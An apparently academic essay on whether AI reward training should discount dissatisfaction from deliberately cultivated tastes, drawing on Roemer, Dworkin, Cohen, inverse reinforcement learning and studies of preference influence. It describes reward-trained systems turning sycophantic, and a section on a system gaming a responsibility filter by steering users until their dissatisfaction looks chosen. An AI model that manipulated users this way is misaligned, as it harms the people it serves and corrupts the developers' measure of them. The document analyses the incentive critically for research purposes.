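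The argument assumes that cultivated and unchosen tastes look alike. Perhaps people who train their ears become fussier about bad metre than people who grew up with verse. A strong dislike of clumsy lines would then be some evidence of training. But developers could discover this pattern only by studying people whose histories they already knew, and it would mislead them about anyone whose training was unchosen, such as someone who had a strict verse teacher at age six.

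### Goals and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a related result about inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour, subject to any biases the person has. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

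For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. If C always picks metrical answers, C may like metre and choose well, hate metre and choose as badly as possible, or want nothing and pick out of habit. These explanations fit equally well even if the observer knows what C would do in every situation.

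Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given explanation. The explanation that C is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what C does is little longer than a description of C's behaviour. Reversing both the goals and the planner gives an explanation of about the same length in which C wants the opposite. A realistic explanation, with particular biases of particular sizes, is probably longer than these implausible ones, though they argue for this without proving it.

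People nevertheless judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that observation alone can't supply these assumptions. Developers can therefore still infer preferences, but they have to build in some assumptions themselves.

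The theorem is about a person's present goals, whereas Mia and Tom differ only in their past. It still matters for a filter, because whether a choice was responsible depends partly on what the person wanted and understood at the time. Even with a complete record of Tom's ear training, developers would have to decide whether he wanted the taste and knew what he would lose by acquiring it, or drifted into it through habit and false beliefs. To do so, they would have to separate his goals from his mistakes, which they can't do from behaviour alone.

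### What researchers have shown since

Later work has measured the ambiguity more precisely. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) characterises how much remains unknown about the reward function under each of the most common models of behaviour. It also gives exact conditions for how far real behaviour can depart from a model before the model leads to wrong conclusions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that an incorrect model of behaviour almost always leads to an incorrect reward function, and that in some settings a tiny error in the model can produce an almost unlimited error in the inferred rewards.

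Their own method trains a network to predict rewards from behaviour, using examples for which the true rewards are known, instead of assuming a model. Given enough data, its predictions approach the best accuracy the behaviour permits, provided people behave the same way during training and afterwards. The method came close to the maximum score on an existing benchmark. On robotics tasks, it inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations about as accurately as those demonstrations allowed.

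Developers could try the same approach with chosen tastes. They would recruit people with known histories, give each a responsibility score, and train a model to predict the scores from comparisons. The main problem would be assigning the scores. A researcher who sets someone a task knows the goal, but nobody can assign Tom a different childhood. Followers of Dworkin would also score the same history differently from followers of Cohen. And the model would have to make the same prediction for Mia as for Tom, because their comparisons would be identical.

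Researchers can sometimes infer people's beliefs by making an assumption about what those people want. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of professional tennis, where assuming that servers want to win lets us work out what they believe about how different serves affect their chances. We would also want to know what C expected to lose by taking up a taste for metrical prose when deciding how much of the shortfall C could have foreseen. But we can't assume why people take up a taste as safely as we can assume that tennis players want to win.

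The same paper reports that some predictions about behaviour in new conditions hold whichever possible reward function is the true one. This helps ordinary training, since a system may be able to please C without settling what C is really like. It doesn't help with r, which is a judgement about C's past.

### Ranking people within types

John Roemer's method of ranking people accounts for responsibility without investigating anyone's history. In *Equality of opportunity* (Roemer, 2002), society first decides which circumstances people aren't responsible for. People with the same circumstances belong to the same type. Their results still differ, and Roemer uses "effort" to mean whatever society does hold them responsible for.

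He treats people as equally responsible if they rank equally for effort within their own types, because circumstances affect how much effort people in a type tend to make, and no individual member is responsible for that. Suppose effort is spread evenly between 1 and 2 in an advantaged type and between 0.25 and 1.25 in a disadvantaged one. Someone in the disadvantaged type who makes an effort of 1.25 ranks at the top of that type but would rank only a quarter of the way up the advantaged one.

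Finally, Roemer looks for the policy that maximises

∫₀¹ minₜ uₜ(q) dq,

where uₜ(q) is the result for a person at rank q in type t. This is the mean-of-mins objective from the economists' models, with ranks standing in for what people are responsible for. Roemer was not especially attached to it, and said he had no strong preference between it and min-of-means.

Effort is hard to observe, so Roemer infers it from results. He assumes that more effort always leads to a better result, and that effort explains every difference in results between people of the same type under the same policy. The person with the best result in a type must then have made the most effort. Developers could therefore apply the method knowing only each person's type and satisfaction score.

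The word "effort" fits satisfaction badly. Tom worked hard to train his ear, and the method would give him a low rank for it. Here, effort has to mean something like keeping one's tastes easy to satisfy.

Suppose speakers of two languages use a system that supports one of the languages badly, and each language has equal numbers of people at the bottom, middle and top ranks. Developers can keep the current system, train it more on the badly supported language, or train it more on tastes that are hard to satisfy.

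| Policy | Scores in the well supported language | Scores in the badly supported language | Average | Lowest score | Roemer's objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current system | 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| More training on the language | 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| More training on difficult tastes | 0.45, 0.55, 0.70 | 0.35, 0.40, 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

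Under the current system, the badly supported language has the lower score at every rank, so Roemer's objective is the average of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60. Maximising the average score would keep this system. The max-min objective would select more training on difficult tastes, which most helps the person with the lowest score. Roemer's objective would select more training on the badly supported language, because it prioritises the gap between languages and treats differences within a language as people's own responsibility.

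We can also use the ranks to calculate a responsibility score, r. Suppose C is at the bottom rank in the badly supported language and scores 0.20 under the current system, 0.70 less than the best-served people. The languages are 0.30 apart at every rank, so the method attributes 0.30 of C's shortfall to language and the other 0.40 to C. That makes r 0.40/0.70, or about 0.57. The only information about C that the method uses is C's language and score.

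### When bad luck counts as choice

Suppose C also writes in a regional dialect that the system handles poorly, and this lowers C's score by 0.25. Dialect wasn't on the list of circumstances, so the method counted that 0.25 as C's responsibility. If developers add dialect to the list, C is responsible for only 0.15 of the shortfall, and r falls from 0.57 to 0.21.

Roemer acknowledged this problem, calling his assumption conservative, in the political sense too, because it attributes a lot to effort and little to circumstance. In *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, Roemer (2024) says that studies using incomplete lists of circumstances can only give a lower bound on how much inequality is due to them. The error therefore tends to count against people whose disadvantages nobody recorded.

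A longer list of circumstances makes the types smaller. In Roemer's example, five circumstances divide a population into 128 types. In a population of about a million, each type has roughly 8,000 members, enough to estimate the spread of results within it fairly reliably. A panel of 1,500 raters would have about 12 people per type, and one more yes-or-no circumstance would cut that to 6. Sweden's records on all its residents allow for more than a thousand types, but Roemer says hardly any other country has data this good.

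A system could try to fill the gaps by inferring users' traits from their conversations, such as dialect from spelling or schooling from vocabulary. These guesses could lengthen the list of circumstances, but a trait can predict a taste without showing whether the taste was chosen. A fondness for Latin poetry may predict Tom's love of metre because he took up both for the same reason.

Roemer rejected a collaborator's similar proposal to treat brain scans as circumstances. As a compatibilist, he thinks people can be responsible for actions that have physical causes. Every action has a corresponding brain state, whether or not the person is responsible for it, so finding the brain state doesn't excuse anyone. He would count such data as an excuse only with a theory of what causes the action. Developers would need the same kind of theory before letting an inferred trait lower r.

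Another objection is that judging people by the groups they resemble fails to treat them as individuals. *Fairness in Machine Learning* discusses this objection and the reply that even a test of individual ability relies on generalisations from past test-takers. I think the reply is right, but a more accurate test is still fairer, and a system that sees only how Mia and Tom write may have no way to make its guess more accurate.

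### Noise and disagreement

Roemer admits in a footnote that his method doesn't distinguish luck from effort. With satisfaction scores, some of the luck is measurement error. If nine people of the same type all have true scores of 0.50, and the errors in their measured scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, the lowest score will be about 0.35 on average and the highest about 0.65. The method would hold the lowest scorer responsible for that gap of 0.30, even though it is entirely measurement error.

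Developers can check for this by splitting each person's comparisons in half and fitting a reward model to each half. If the two models rank people very differently, the ranks are mostly noise. The check would miss lasting bad luck, however, because C's dialect would lower C's score in both halves.

Noise is also hard to separate from weak preferences. If s is the amount of noise in a person's answers, the Bradley–Terry model becomes

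P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u₁ − u₂)/s)).

Only the ratio (u₁ − u₂)/s affects the answers. Someone with a two-point preference and a noise level of 1 therefore gives the same answers as a more careless person with a four-point preference and a noise level of 2. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) avoids the problem by assuming that everyone has the same noise level. This makes it possible to study real disagreement between people, but it also makes a careless rater look like someone with a weak preference.

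They show that real disagreement can mislead ordinary training. In one version of their example, 70% of people prefer the first of two outputs by one point, and the other 30% prefer the second by ten points. The second output is better on average by 2.3 points, but people choose the first about 51% of the time, so a reward model trained on everyone's pooled choices ranks the first higher.

Aouad and colleagues propose training the reward model only to predict which output more people choose, without trying to match how often they choose it. They prove that this recovers the average person's ranking if tastes vary symmetrically around the average. They also test the method on simulated users calibrated to real people, without assuming symmetry. Disagreement with the population's true preferences fell from 12% to 8%. The angle between the estimated and true average preferences, which would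 be zero for a perfect estimate, fell from 63 to 41 degrees.

That helps with estimating averages, but it doesn't solve the 70/30 example, where tastes aren't symmetric and the majority still chooses the worse output. It also isn't meant to track individuals, and a responsibility filter requires identifying whose dissatisfaction is being discounted.

### Do equal ranks mean equal responsibility?

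Even with a perfect list and no noise, people with equal ranks may have done very different things. Jenkins, in *Effort as Responsibility*, compares two students, both near the bottom of their types. One is idle at an expensive private school. The other goes to school in a poor town and has concluded, perhaps too pessimistically, that nothing she does there will lead anywhere. Roemer's method treats them as equally responsible, though Jenkins thinks the second student's results reflect something other than a failure to try.

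Jenkins also uses smoking, one of Roemer's own examples. A sociable steelworker whose friends all smoke may need a lot of restraint to stop at two cigarettes a night, while a colleague who prefers to go straight home smokes none and needs no restraint. Among professors whose friends don't smoke, the sociable one finds it easier not to smoke. How much people smoke therefore depends on how their preferences fit their surroundings as well as on how hard they try.

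The same could happen with prose. People whose language has a living tradition of spoken verse might pick up a metrical taste without trying, while speakers of another language might need years of practice. Two people could have the same rank among speakers of their own languages even though only one of them did anything deliberate.

Jenkins's deeper objection is about chance. A child happens to see Carl Sagan on television and becomes fascinated by astronomy. If we counted every influence like this as a circumstance, each type would have only one member, so there would be nobody to rank that person against and the method could attribute nothing to effort. Jenkins denies that we can measure people's control over their lives by subtracting circumstances and looking at what remains, but doesn't deny that they have some control.

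Roemer is less impressed by Mathias Risse's objection that people's ranks depend on what others in their type do. Suppose C is the least satisfied of ten speakers of a language, and then five of the others develop even more demanding tastes. C rises to sixth from the bottom without changing. Roemer replied that C can't control how others behave but can control C's own position within the available range. This seems reasonable for a type with thousands of members, but in a type of ten, a few other people can change C's responsibility score.

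Roemer generally answers counterexamples by saying that social scientists want to get things approximately right, and that philosophers hold his theory to an unrealistic standard. I think this answer works better for some uses of the theory than for others. A government that spends more on schools in poor areas doesn't need to know how hard each child tried. Developers can likewise use Roemer's objective to find out which language needs more training. But an individual discount applies the estimated r to C personally, and it doesn't help C that errors average out over thousands of people.

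The fairness researchers who adopted Roemer's ranks haven't worked out how to tell choice from circumstance. In *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, Heidari and colleagues divide a person's recorded features into those the person is accountable for and those they aren't. They take this division as given, leaving experts and the people affected to decide which features belong in each group.

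Heidari and colleagues' main result is that common tests of fairness already contain assumptions about responsibility. Equality of odds, for example, requires equal error rates across groups among people with the same true outcome. To justify this as equality of opportunity, we have to assume that everyone with the same true outcome is equally deserving, but past injustice may have affected those outcomes. Using a real data set, they also found that applying a measure when its moral assumptions are false can seriously harm the disadvantaged group. So it is risky to treat a satisfaction score as a measure of responsibility just because developers have it.

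### Looking for evidence outside the comparisons

Developers could also collect other evidence, such as a record of how a taste changed. If C's past conversations showed a gradual move from plain to metrical prose, developers would at least know that C hadn't always had the taste. The date a taste formed can also matter on its own. Roemer suggests treating everything that happened to a person before an age of moral consent, perhaps 16, as circumstance for which they aren't responsible. Under this rule, Mia's r would be zero, while Tom's could be higher.

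But a change in behaviour doesn't always mean a change in taste. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) is a theoretical study of someone whose preferences are fixed but who is still learning to satisfy them. If we know only that the person's average results approach those of the best strategy, we can infer their favourite action in each situation but nothing general about how they rank the others. With stronger assumptions about how the person learns, we can limit the error, depending on how often each situation comes up.

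So a record of C's gradual move to metrical prose could show C discovering a taste C already had. It might also reveal C's favourite style but not how much C minds the alternatives, which is what a satisfaction score is supposed to measure. This study and those by Schwarzer and Aouad and their colleagues are designed to infer what people want, but none of them tests whether people chose their preferences or examines how they came to have them.

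The simplest way to find out how C acquired the taste is to ask. C may be the only person who knows why the training began and what C expected to lose by it, and Cohen's later view depends on those reasons. Suppose again that 30% of people with the taste cultivated it, and that 80% of them would say so if asked, while 10% of the others would wrongly say the same. The chance that a person cultivated the taste is then 77% if they say they did and 9% if they say they didn't, so developers would learn more from one answer than they did from a million comparisons.

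The 80% and 10% are made up, though, and developers could estimate the real figures only by studying people whose histories they knew from another source. Honest people can be wrong about themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. C might also have a reason to lie if a particular answer led to a larger weight.

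Developers could instead test whether C can still unlearn the taste, perhaps by asking C to read ordinary prose for a few months. If C came to enjoy it, that would show that C could avoid the dissatisfaction from now on, but not how the taste began, since Mia might lose hers easily while Tom cannot lose his. If C didn't come to enjoy it, C may have been unable to change or may not have wanted to. To tell which, developers would again have to separate ability from goals.

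Finally, developers could ask whether C would give up the taste if doing so took no effort. This is close to Dworkin's test of whether people identify with their tastes. Jenkins thinks Roemer's method omits the question of endorsement, but adds that people's endorsements are also open to challenge.

The question is easy to ask and doesn't depend on memory. But it can't distinguish Mia from Tom if both are glad to have the taste, and what the answer implies for r depends on the egalitarian theory. If Tom would keep his taste because of a conviction he already held when he started training, Dworkin would hold him responsible for it, while Cohen, in his later work, would compensate him.

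## What about tastes formed by deprivation or by the AI system itself?

Developers who apply a responsibility filter look for the causes of low satisfaction scores but have no reason to investigate high ones, even though some people are satisfied only because they have learned to expect little. Other people may have acquired their tastes from the AI system itself, which makes it harder to say who is responsible for those tastes.

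### Sour grapes

A hungry fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster used this fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016) to argue against utilitarianism, which judges outcomes by how far people get what they want. The fox loses no satisfaction if he is denied the grapes. But he thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he won't get any, so his lack of interest can hardly justify giving them to somebody else. Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that adjust to what is possible.

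The preface to Elster's book contrasts the fox with a Buddhist, who sets out to want less. A drive the fox isn't aware of changes his desires. The preface also describes the extreme case, in which people's preferences could adapt without limit. Every policy would then satisfy them, so we couldn't use satisfaction to choose between policies.

The economist Amartya Sen, in *The Standard of Living* (1987), similarly separated happiness from other things that make a life go well: "You could be happy, without having much freedom." The philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives the example of Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay and had no chance of promotion. Jayamma didn't complain, because she thought nothing could change.

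Jayamma may not fit Elster's definition of adaptive preferences. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster meant only an unconscious reaction to the pain of wanting something out of reach. On a broader definition, people have adapted whenever they feel better about their lives than their circumstances warrant. That suits Jayamma better, because she understood her situation and saw no point in getting upset.

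### Equally satisfied, badly served

Suppose Rosa speaks a language that chatbots have always handled badly. She has come to expect clumsy answers and no longer minds them, so her satisfaction score is 0.75, the same as A's. If she had A's expectations, she would score the same answers 0.35. C cultivated a taste for metrical prose, knowing it would lower C's satisfaction, and scores 0.25, which the level correction raises to 0.65 if C is fully responsible.

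The table shows how much a small gain to Rosa or C counts, relative to the same gain to A, under a power mean with p = −1.

| Treatment | Rosa | C |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1 | 9 |
| Filter on low scores only | 1 | 1.33 |
| Correction in both directions | 4.59 | 1.33 |

The ordinary filter takes priority away from C but gives Rosa no more than A, although she gets much worse service. To correct scores in both directions, developers could use

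ũ = u + r·d − (1 − s)·e.

Here d is the satisfaction a person has lost through a cultivated taste, and r is their responsibility for it, as before. The new term e is the extra satisfaction that comes from low expectations, and s is the person's responsibility for having them. Rosa's e is 0.40 and her s is 0, so her corrected score is 0.35. Someone who deliberately trained themselves to be content with little would have an s of 1 and keep the full 0.75.

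Developers would therefore have to investigate everyone's history, which preference data don't record. Economists have proposed removing distorted preferences from such data, but Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that this requires an outside standard for deciding which preferences are distorted. They would rather build the reasons behind people's values into the model from the start, though they describe such models as still mostly theoretical.

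A larger weight might not help Rosa much anyway. If she no longer cares about clumsiness, much better answers might raise her score only from 0.75 to 0.78, while the score of someone with A's expectations would rise from 0.35 to 0.80. The second gain is fifteen times as large, but a reward model fitted to Rosa's comparisons would show only the first. To capture the larger gain, developers would have to train on the ratings she would give if she had never lowered her expectations.

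This substitution could serve C's former taste at the expense of C's present one. The objection seems weaker for Rosa, because people who dismiss what they can't have may enjoy it once they have it. Developers could give her good answers for a few months and then ask for new comparisons. If she still didn't mind the clumsy answers, it would be harder to insist that she had been badly off. Developers could also count factual errors in each language, which requires no view about what Rosa ought to want.

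### Can an equality be unjust?

Rosa's case is related to a dispute among luck egalitarians about whether it can be unjust for people to be equally well off. Albertsen and Midtgaard (2014), in *Unjust Equalities*, distinguish an asymmetrical view, on which only inequalities that come from luck are unjust, from a symmetrical view, on which equalities that come from luck are unjust too.

Their main example comes from Shlomi Segall, who defends the asymmetrical view. Prudent and Lazy live on a desert island. Prudent goes fishing and gets 20 units of welfare, while Lazy rests on the beach and has 10. Then a big fish washes up next to Lazy, who now has 20 too. Segall sees nothing unjust in this. Albertsen and Midtgaard would divide the windfall equally, leaving Lazy with 15 and Prudent with 25. If the fish had washed up next to Prudent instead, both sides would divide it equally, with the same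 result.

Albertsen and Midtgaard argue that equality can make some people pay for other people's choices. They cite Will Kymlicka's example of a tennis player and a gardener who start with equal options. The tennis player chooses leisure and the gardener chooses income, so equalising their incomes would make the gardener subsidise the tennis player's leisure. Segall could reply that his view is easier to combine with a guarantee that everyone's basic needs are met. Albertsen and Midtgaard accept this, but say it shows only that equality can conflict with other values.

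The argument is strong in the gardener's case, because the gardener loses money, but weaker in the case of Prudent, who loses nothing when the fish reaches Lazy. Albertsen and Midtgaard say that she gives up the share she would get if people evened out luck, but this assumes she was entitled to a share.

The dispute affects what a filter should do if C gets lucky. Suppose a developer happens to add an archive of verse to the training data, and C's score rises to 0.75. A correction of 0.40 brings C's score to 1.15, and a small gain to C then counts only 0.43 times as much as the same gain to A. Training would then lower C's satisfaction to raise A's, as the symmetrical view seems to recommend. If developers cap corrected scores at the average, C and A count equally, which fits the asymmetrical view.

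For Rosa, what we measure matters more than which of these views we hold. She and A have made equally responsible choices. They are also equally satisfied, but only because her low expectations happen to offset her bad service. On the asymmetrical view, nothing is wrong with that. But if we measure the quality of the answers they get, Rosa is worse off through bad luck, which is wrong on both views.

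### When the system changes what people want

People's tastes can come from their own choices or from the world around them, but an AI system can also change the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that this makes it unclear what it means to align a system with a person. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) developed a formal theory of the problem, in which a person's reward function can change over time and the system's actions can affect how it changes.

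In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first one gets a reward of −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then gives each later one +100. If training adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, changing him earns a higher total than doing nothing from the third step on.

Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences avoids this only if he starts out uninterested in conspiracies. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, then by that standard the system should keep him one, and even convert him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They compare eight objectives and find that each can either encourage influence people wouldn't want or make the system so cautious that it often does nothing. One of their proposals allows only policies that all of a person's possible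 selves consider at least as good as inaction, which in Bob's case rules out everything except inaction.

Carroll and colleagues also show that influence which seemed sinister may seem welcome if we change the story but keep the same mathematics. The numbers for Bob could describe someone who hates opera until a patient friend takes him to a few performances. So we couldn't tell whether the influence was legitimate even from a complete record of how a person's ratings changed.

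### How much do people change?

The best evidence comes from trials that randomly assign people to different systems. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran five studies of sycophantic AI, which affirms whatever the user thinks. In the longest, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot in 12 sessions over three weeks, or had no sessions. All three chatbots were GPT-4o with different instructions.

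Afterwards, people in the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They didn't spend less time with other people. People in the neutral group felt better understood by humans than by the chatbot, with a gap of 0.56 points, while the gap in the sycophantic group was only 0.13 points. The narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction between the groups.

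This resembles an expensive taste, because people are now less satisfied with the same friends. But the effect is small, and the social-satisfaction measure was exploratory. The researchers also chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. It is unknown whether the effect grows or fades over a longer period.

Other experiments found that people's preferences shift towards AI. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human next time, even if they hadn't chosen the AI the first time. The researchers first measured this right after one conversation, when any effect might be temporary, so they added a month-long study of daily use with OpenAI. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, participants in every group felt closer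 to the chatbot and found it more useful as the sessions went on.

A responsibility score would need a causal claim about one individual, which neither trials nor field studies can establish. A trial can show that a system changed people on average, but not that it changed C. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) compares the main ways of studying people's long-term use of AI. Trials allow tight control but lose participants over time. Field studies can follow whole populations, though they can't establish causes.

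### Why training favours agreement

Developers can end up with a sycophantic system without wanting one. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse what happens when a user states a false belief. In their idealised model, the probability of each answer after training is proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the reward (not the responsibility score) and β is how strongly training favours high rewards.

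Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user half the time, and agreeing answers get one more point of reward than corrections. Training raises the rate of agreement to 73% with β at 1, and to 88% with β at 2. If the model originally agreed only 2% of the time, training with β at 1 raises the rate to about 5%. Training therefore has much less effect on a model that already gives the right answer almost every time.

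Shapira and colleagues tested how often agreement earns a higher reward than correction by adding a user's mistaken opinion to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement got the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. When they sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

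Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of agreeing answers, just large enough to stop training from increasing agreement. In the example above, the penalty would be one point. They proved that this changes the trained policy as little as possible, but didn't test whether it preserves the other benefits of training. The remedy also depends on detecting agreement reliably, which is difficult when an answer agrees only by implication.

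An egalitarian objective could make the problem worse. If C is dissatisfied because the system keeps correcting C's mistakes, agreeing with C instead would raise C's score. At p = −1, that gain counts nine times as much as the same gain to A. C might then get used to agreement and be even less satisfied with a later model that corrects mistakes. Nobody has tested the whole sequence, but the evidence makes each step plausible.

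### Who answers for the taste?

People who keep using a pleasant chatbot aren't necessarily choosing to find their friends less satisfying, so their continued use is a weak reason to hold them responsible for that dissatisfaction. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three styles of chatbot, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. These people tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. The participants didn't know which chatbot was which, and few users can foresee that a chatbot might make their friends less satisfying, since researchers have only just measured this effect.

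Developers have a better chance of foreseeing it, because they choose the training data and the objective and can run trials. They can also penalise agreement. So they seem to carry most of the responsibility when users have no warning. Users who carry on after a clear warning, with a good alternative available, are more responsible, but that doesn't excuse developers for training the system that way.

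Suppose C lost 0.10 through deliberate ear training and another 0.30 because the system kept supplying increasingly ornate prose. If C is responsible only for the ear training, r is 0.25 and a gain to C counts 4.59 times as much as the same gain to A. If C is also responsible for half of the system's contribution, r is 0.63 and the gain counts 2.25 times as much. If C is responsible for the whole loss, it counts 1.33 times as much.

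Adjusting r can't assign the developer its share of responsibility, because the developer isn't a stakeholder and loses nothing whether r is low or high. If r is low, A and B give up satisfaction to make up for something the developer did, and if r is high, C bears the loss. A fairer arrangement would make the developer provide a separate remedy, perhaps by building C a version that takes nothing from other users, or by helping C lose the taste if C wants to.

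### Making dissatisfaction look chosen

A responsibility filter also creates its own incentive. If developers calculate r from a person's history with the system, the system's behaviour can change r. The easiest way to raise the objective during training may then be to make C look responsible.

Suppose A and B each score 0.75, and C scores 0.25 with an r of 0. C would score 0.65 without the taste. The objective corrects C's score for whatever C is responsible for, then takes the power mean of the three scores at p = −1.

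| What the system does | C's actual score | r | C's corrected score | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Gives C better answers | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Makes C's taste look chosen | 0.25 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Makes C fussier, and the taste look chosen | 0.20 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

Making the taste look chosen raises the objective more than twice as much as giving C better answers, though it makes nobody more satisfied. In the last row, C is worse off than at the start, but the objective is as high as in the row above. Once r reaches 1, the correction cancels any further loss that C's taste causes.

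The system could do this in ordinary conversation. It could offer C a course in appreciating metre, mention in passing that plain prose may become less enjoyable, and get C's agreement. It could also ask leading questions until C described an old taste as a decision. The system wouldn't need to plan any of this, because training only has to reinforce replies that tend to come before a rise in r.

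Bob's preferences had to change before the system benefited, but here changing the record is enough, even if C's preferences stay the same. Lowering C's weight creates a similar incentive. W rises from 0.45 to 0.68 if C's weight falls to a ninth of A's, and to 0.75 if C drops out.

### Fixing the scores in advance

The obvious remedy is to calculate the responsibility scores before users interact with the system and keep them fixed. If C's r stays at 0, making C fussier lowers W from 0.45 to 0.39, so training penalizes it.

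Developers would have to fix the whole correction, not just r. If they fixed C's r at 1 but kept updating their measure of how much satisfaction C has lost through the taste, C's corrected score would stay at 0.65 however fussy C became. If they instead fixed the correction at 0.40, a fall in C's actual score to 0.20 would lower the corrected score to 0.60 and W from 0.71 to 0.69.

The drawback is that the scores go out of date. If C spends a year trying to enjoy plain prose again and fails, C has a much better excuse than before, but the correction stays at 0.40. Someone who cultivates an expensive taste after the cut-off date gets no discount. New users have no score, and if developers assess them later, the system may already have influenced them. This is similar to reward lock-in, except that it preserves an old judgement about C instead of C's old preferences.

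Developers could instead update the scores using data from people who don't use the system, to estimate how tastes would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues consider a comparable objective based on how preferences would evolve naturally. They object that it forgoes any improvement the system could make to people's preferences and can still lead to unwanted influence. A comparison group would also show only average changes, and may be increasingly hard to find. *Tailored to you* cites surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and over half of British adults reported using AI every day.

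## What would mistakes and false claims do to the discount?

Fixing responsibility scores in advance stops the system from changing them, but developers still have to set them correctly. Even a fairly accurate test could discount mostly the wrong people. Anyone who knows about the discount also has a reason to mislead the testers.

### Flagging the wrong people

Suppose a system has 1,000 stakeholders, 50 of whom have cultivated their dissatisfaction, and developers have a test that catches 90% of those 50 but wrongly flags 10% of the other 950. The test flags 45 people correctly and 95 wrongly, so about two thirds of the 140 people who lose priority have done nothing to deserve it.

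The result depends heavily on how common cultivated dissatisfaction is, even though the test stays the same.

| People with cultivated dissatisfaction, out of 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Wrongly flagged, as a share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 92% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 68% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 300 | 270 | 70 | 21% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 10% |

Developers could do better by testing only people with low scores. If 200 people score low, including all 50 with cultivated tastes, the test flags 45 people correctly and 15 wrongly. But people who score low because of an unrecorded dialect may look like people with cultivated tastes. If the test wrongly flags 30% of the other 150 people instead of 10%, it flags 45 people wrongly, and half of the flags are wrong again.

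A wrong flag can do a lot of harm. In the earlier example where developers could trade A's and B's satisfaction for C's, C ended up at 0.41 without a filter and at 0.18 with a full correction. If C's low score was really due to bad luck, the mistake deprives C of more than half the satisfaction it would have had.

### How sure should developers be?

Let a be the harm of wrongly discounting someone and b the harm of wrongly leaving someone's priority alone. If q is the probability that C is responsible, discounting C has an expected harm of (1 − q)a, and not discounting C has an expected harm of qb. Developers should therefore discount only if

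(1 − q)a < qb, or equivalently q > a / (a + b).

If a is three times b, the threshold is 0.75. If a is ten times b, it is 0.91.

In the first example, the probability that a flagged person is responsible is 45/140, or 0.32. Developers with a threshold of 0.75 should ignore the test. It would be useful to them if more than a quarter of the people tested had cultivated their dissatisfaction, or if it wrongly flagged fewer than about 1.6% of those who had not.

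We can roughly estimate a and b from the trading example. C loses 0.23 if we wrongly apply the discount, while A and B lose 0.23 each if we wrongly leave C's priority alone. If we add up the losses equally, b is twice a and the threshold is only one third. To get a threshold of 0.75, we have to count a unit lost by C as six times as bad as a unit lost by A or B. An egalitarian could easily accept that, since the power mean at p = −1 gives C's loss nine times the weight at the starting scores.

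Instead of using a threshold, developers could scale the discount to the probability and give every flagged person an r of 0.32. The correction then raises a score of 0.25 to 0.38, and the person's weight relative to A falls from 9 to 3.9. The 95 innocent people lose more than half of their priority, while the 45 others keep about three times the priority that a full discount would leave them. Scaling therefore makes each error smaller than it would be under a threshold but increases the number of errors.

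Whether this is an improvement depends on how harm grows with the size of the error. Let t be the share of the full discount that developers apply. If harm is proportional to the error, the expected harm is t(1 − q)a + (1 − t)qb. That is a straight line in t, so the best choice is always no discount or the full one. If harm grows with the square of the error, the best choice is

t = qb / (qb + (1 − q)a).

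When a equals b, this is q, so scaling the discount to the probability is exactly right. When a is three times b, the discount should be smaller.

| Probability of responsibility | Threshold rule, a = 3b | Scaled to the probability | Squared harms, a = 3b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | none | 32% | 14% |
| 0.50 | none | 50% | 25% |
| 0.75 | either | 75% | 50% |
| 0.90 | full | 90% | 75% |

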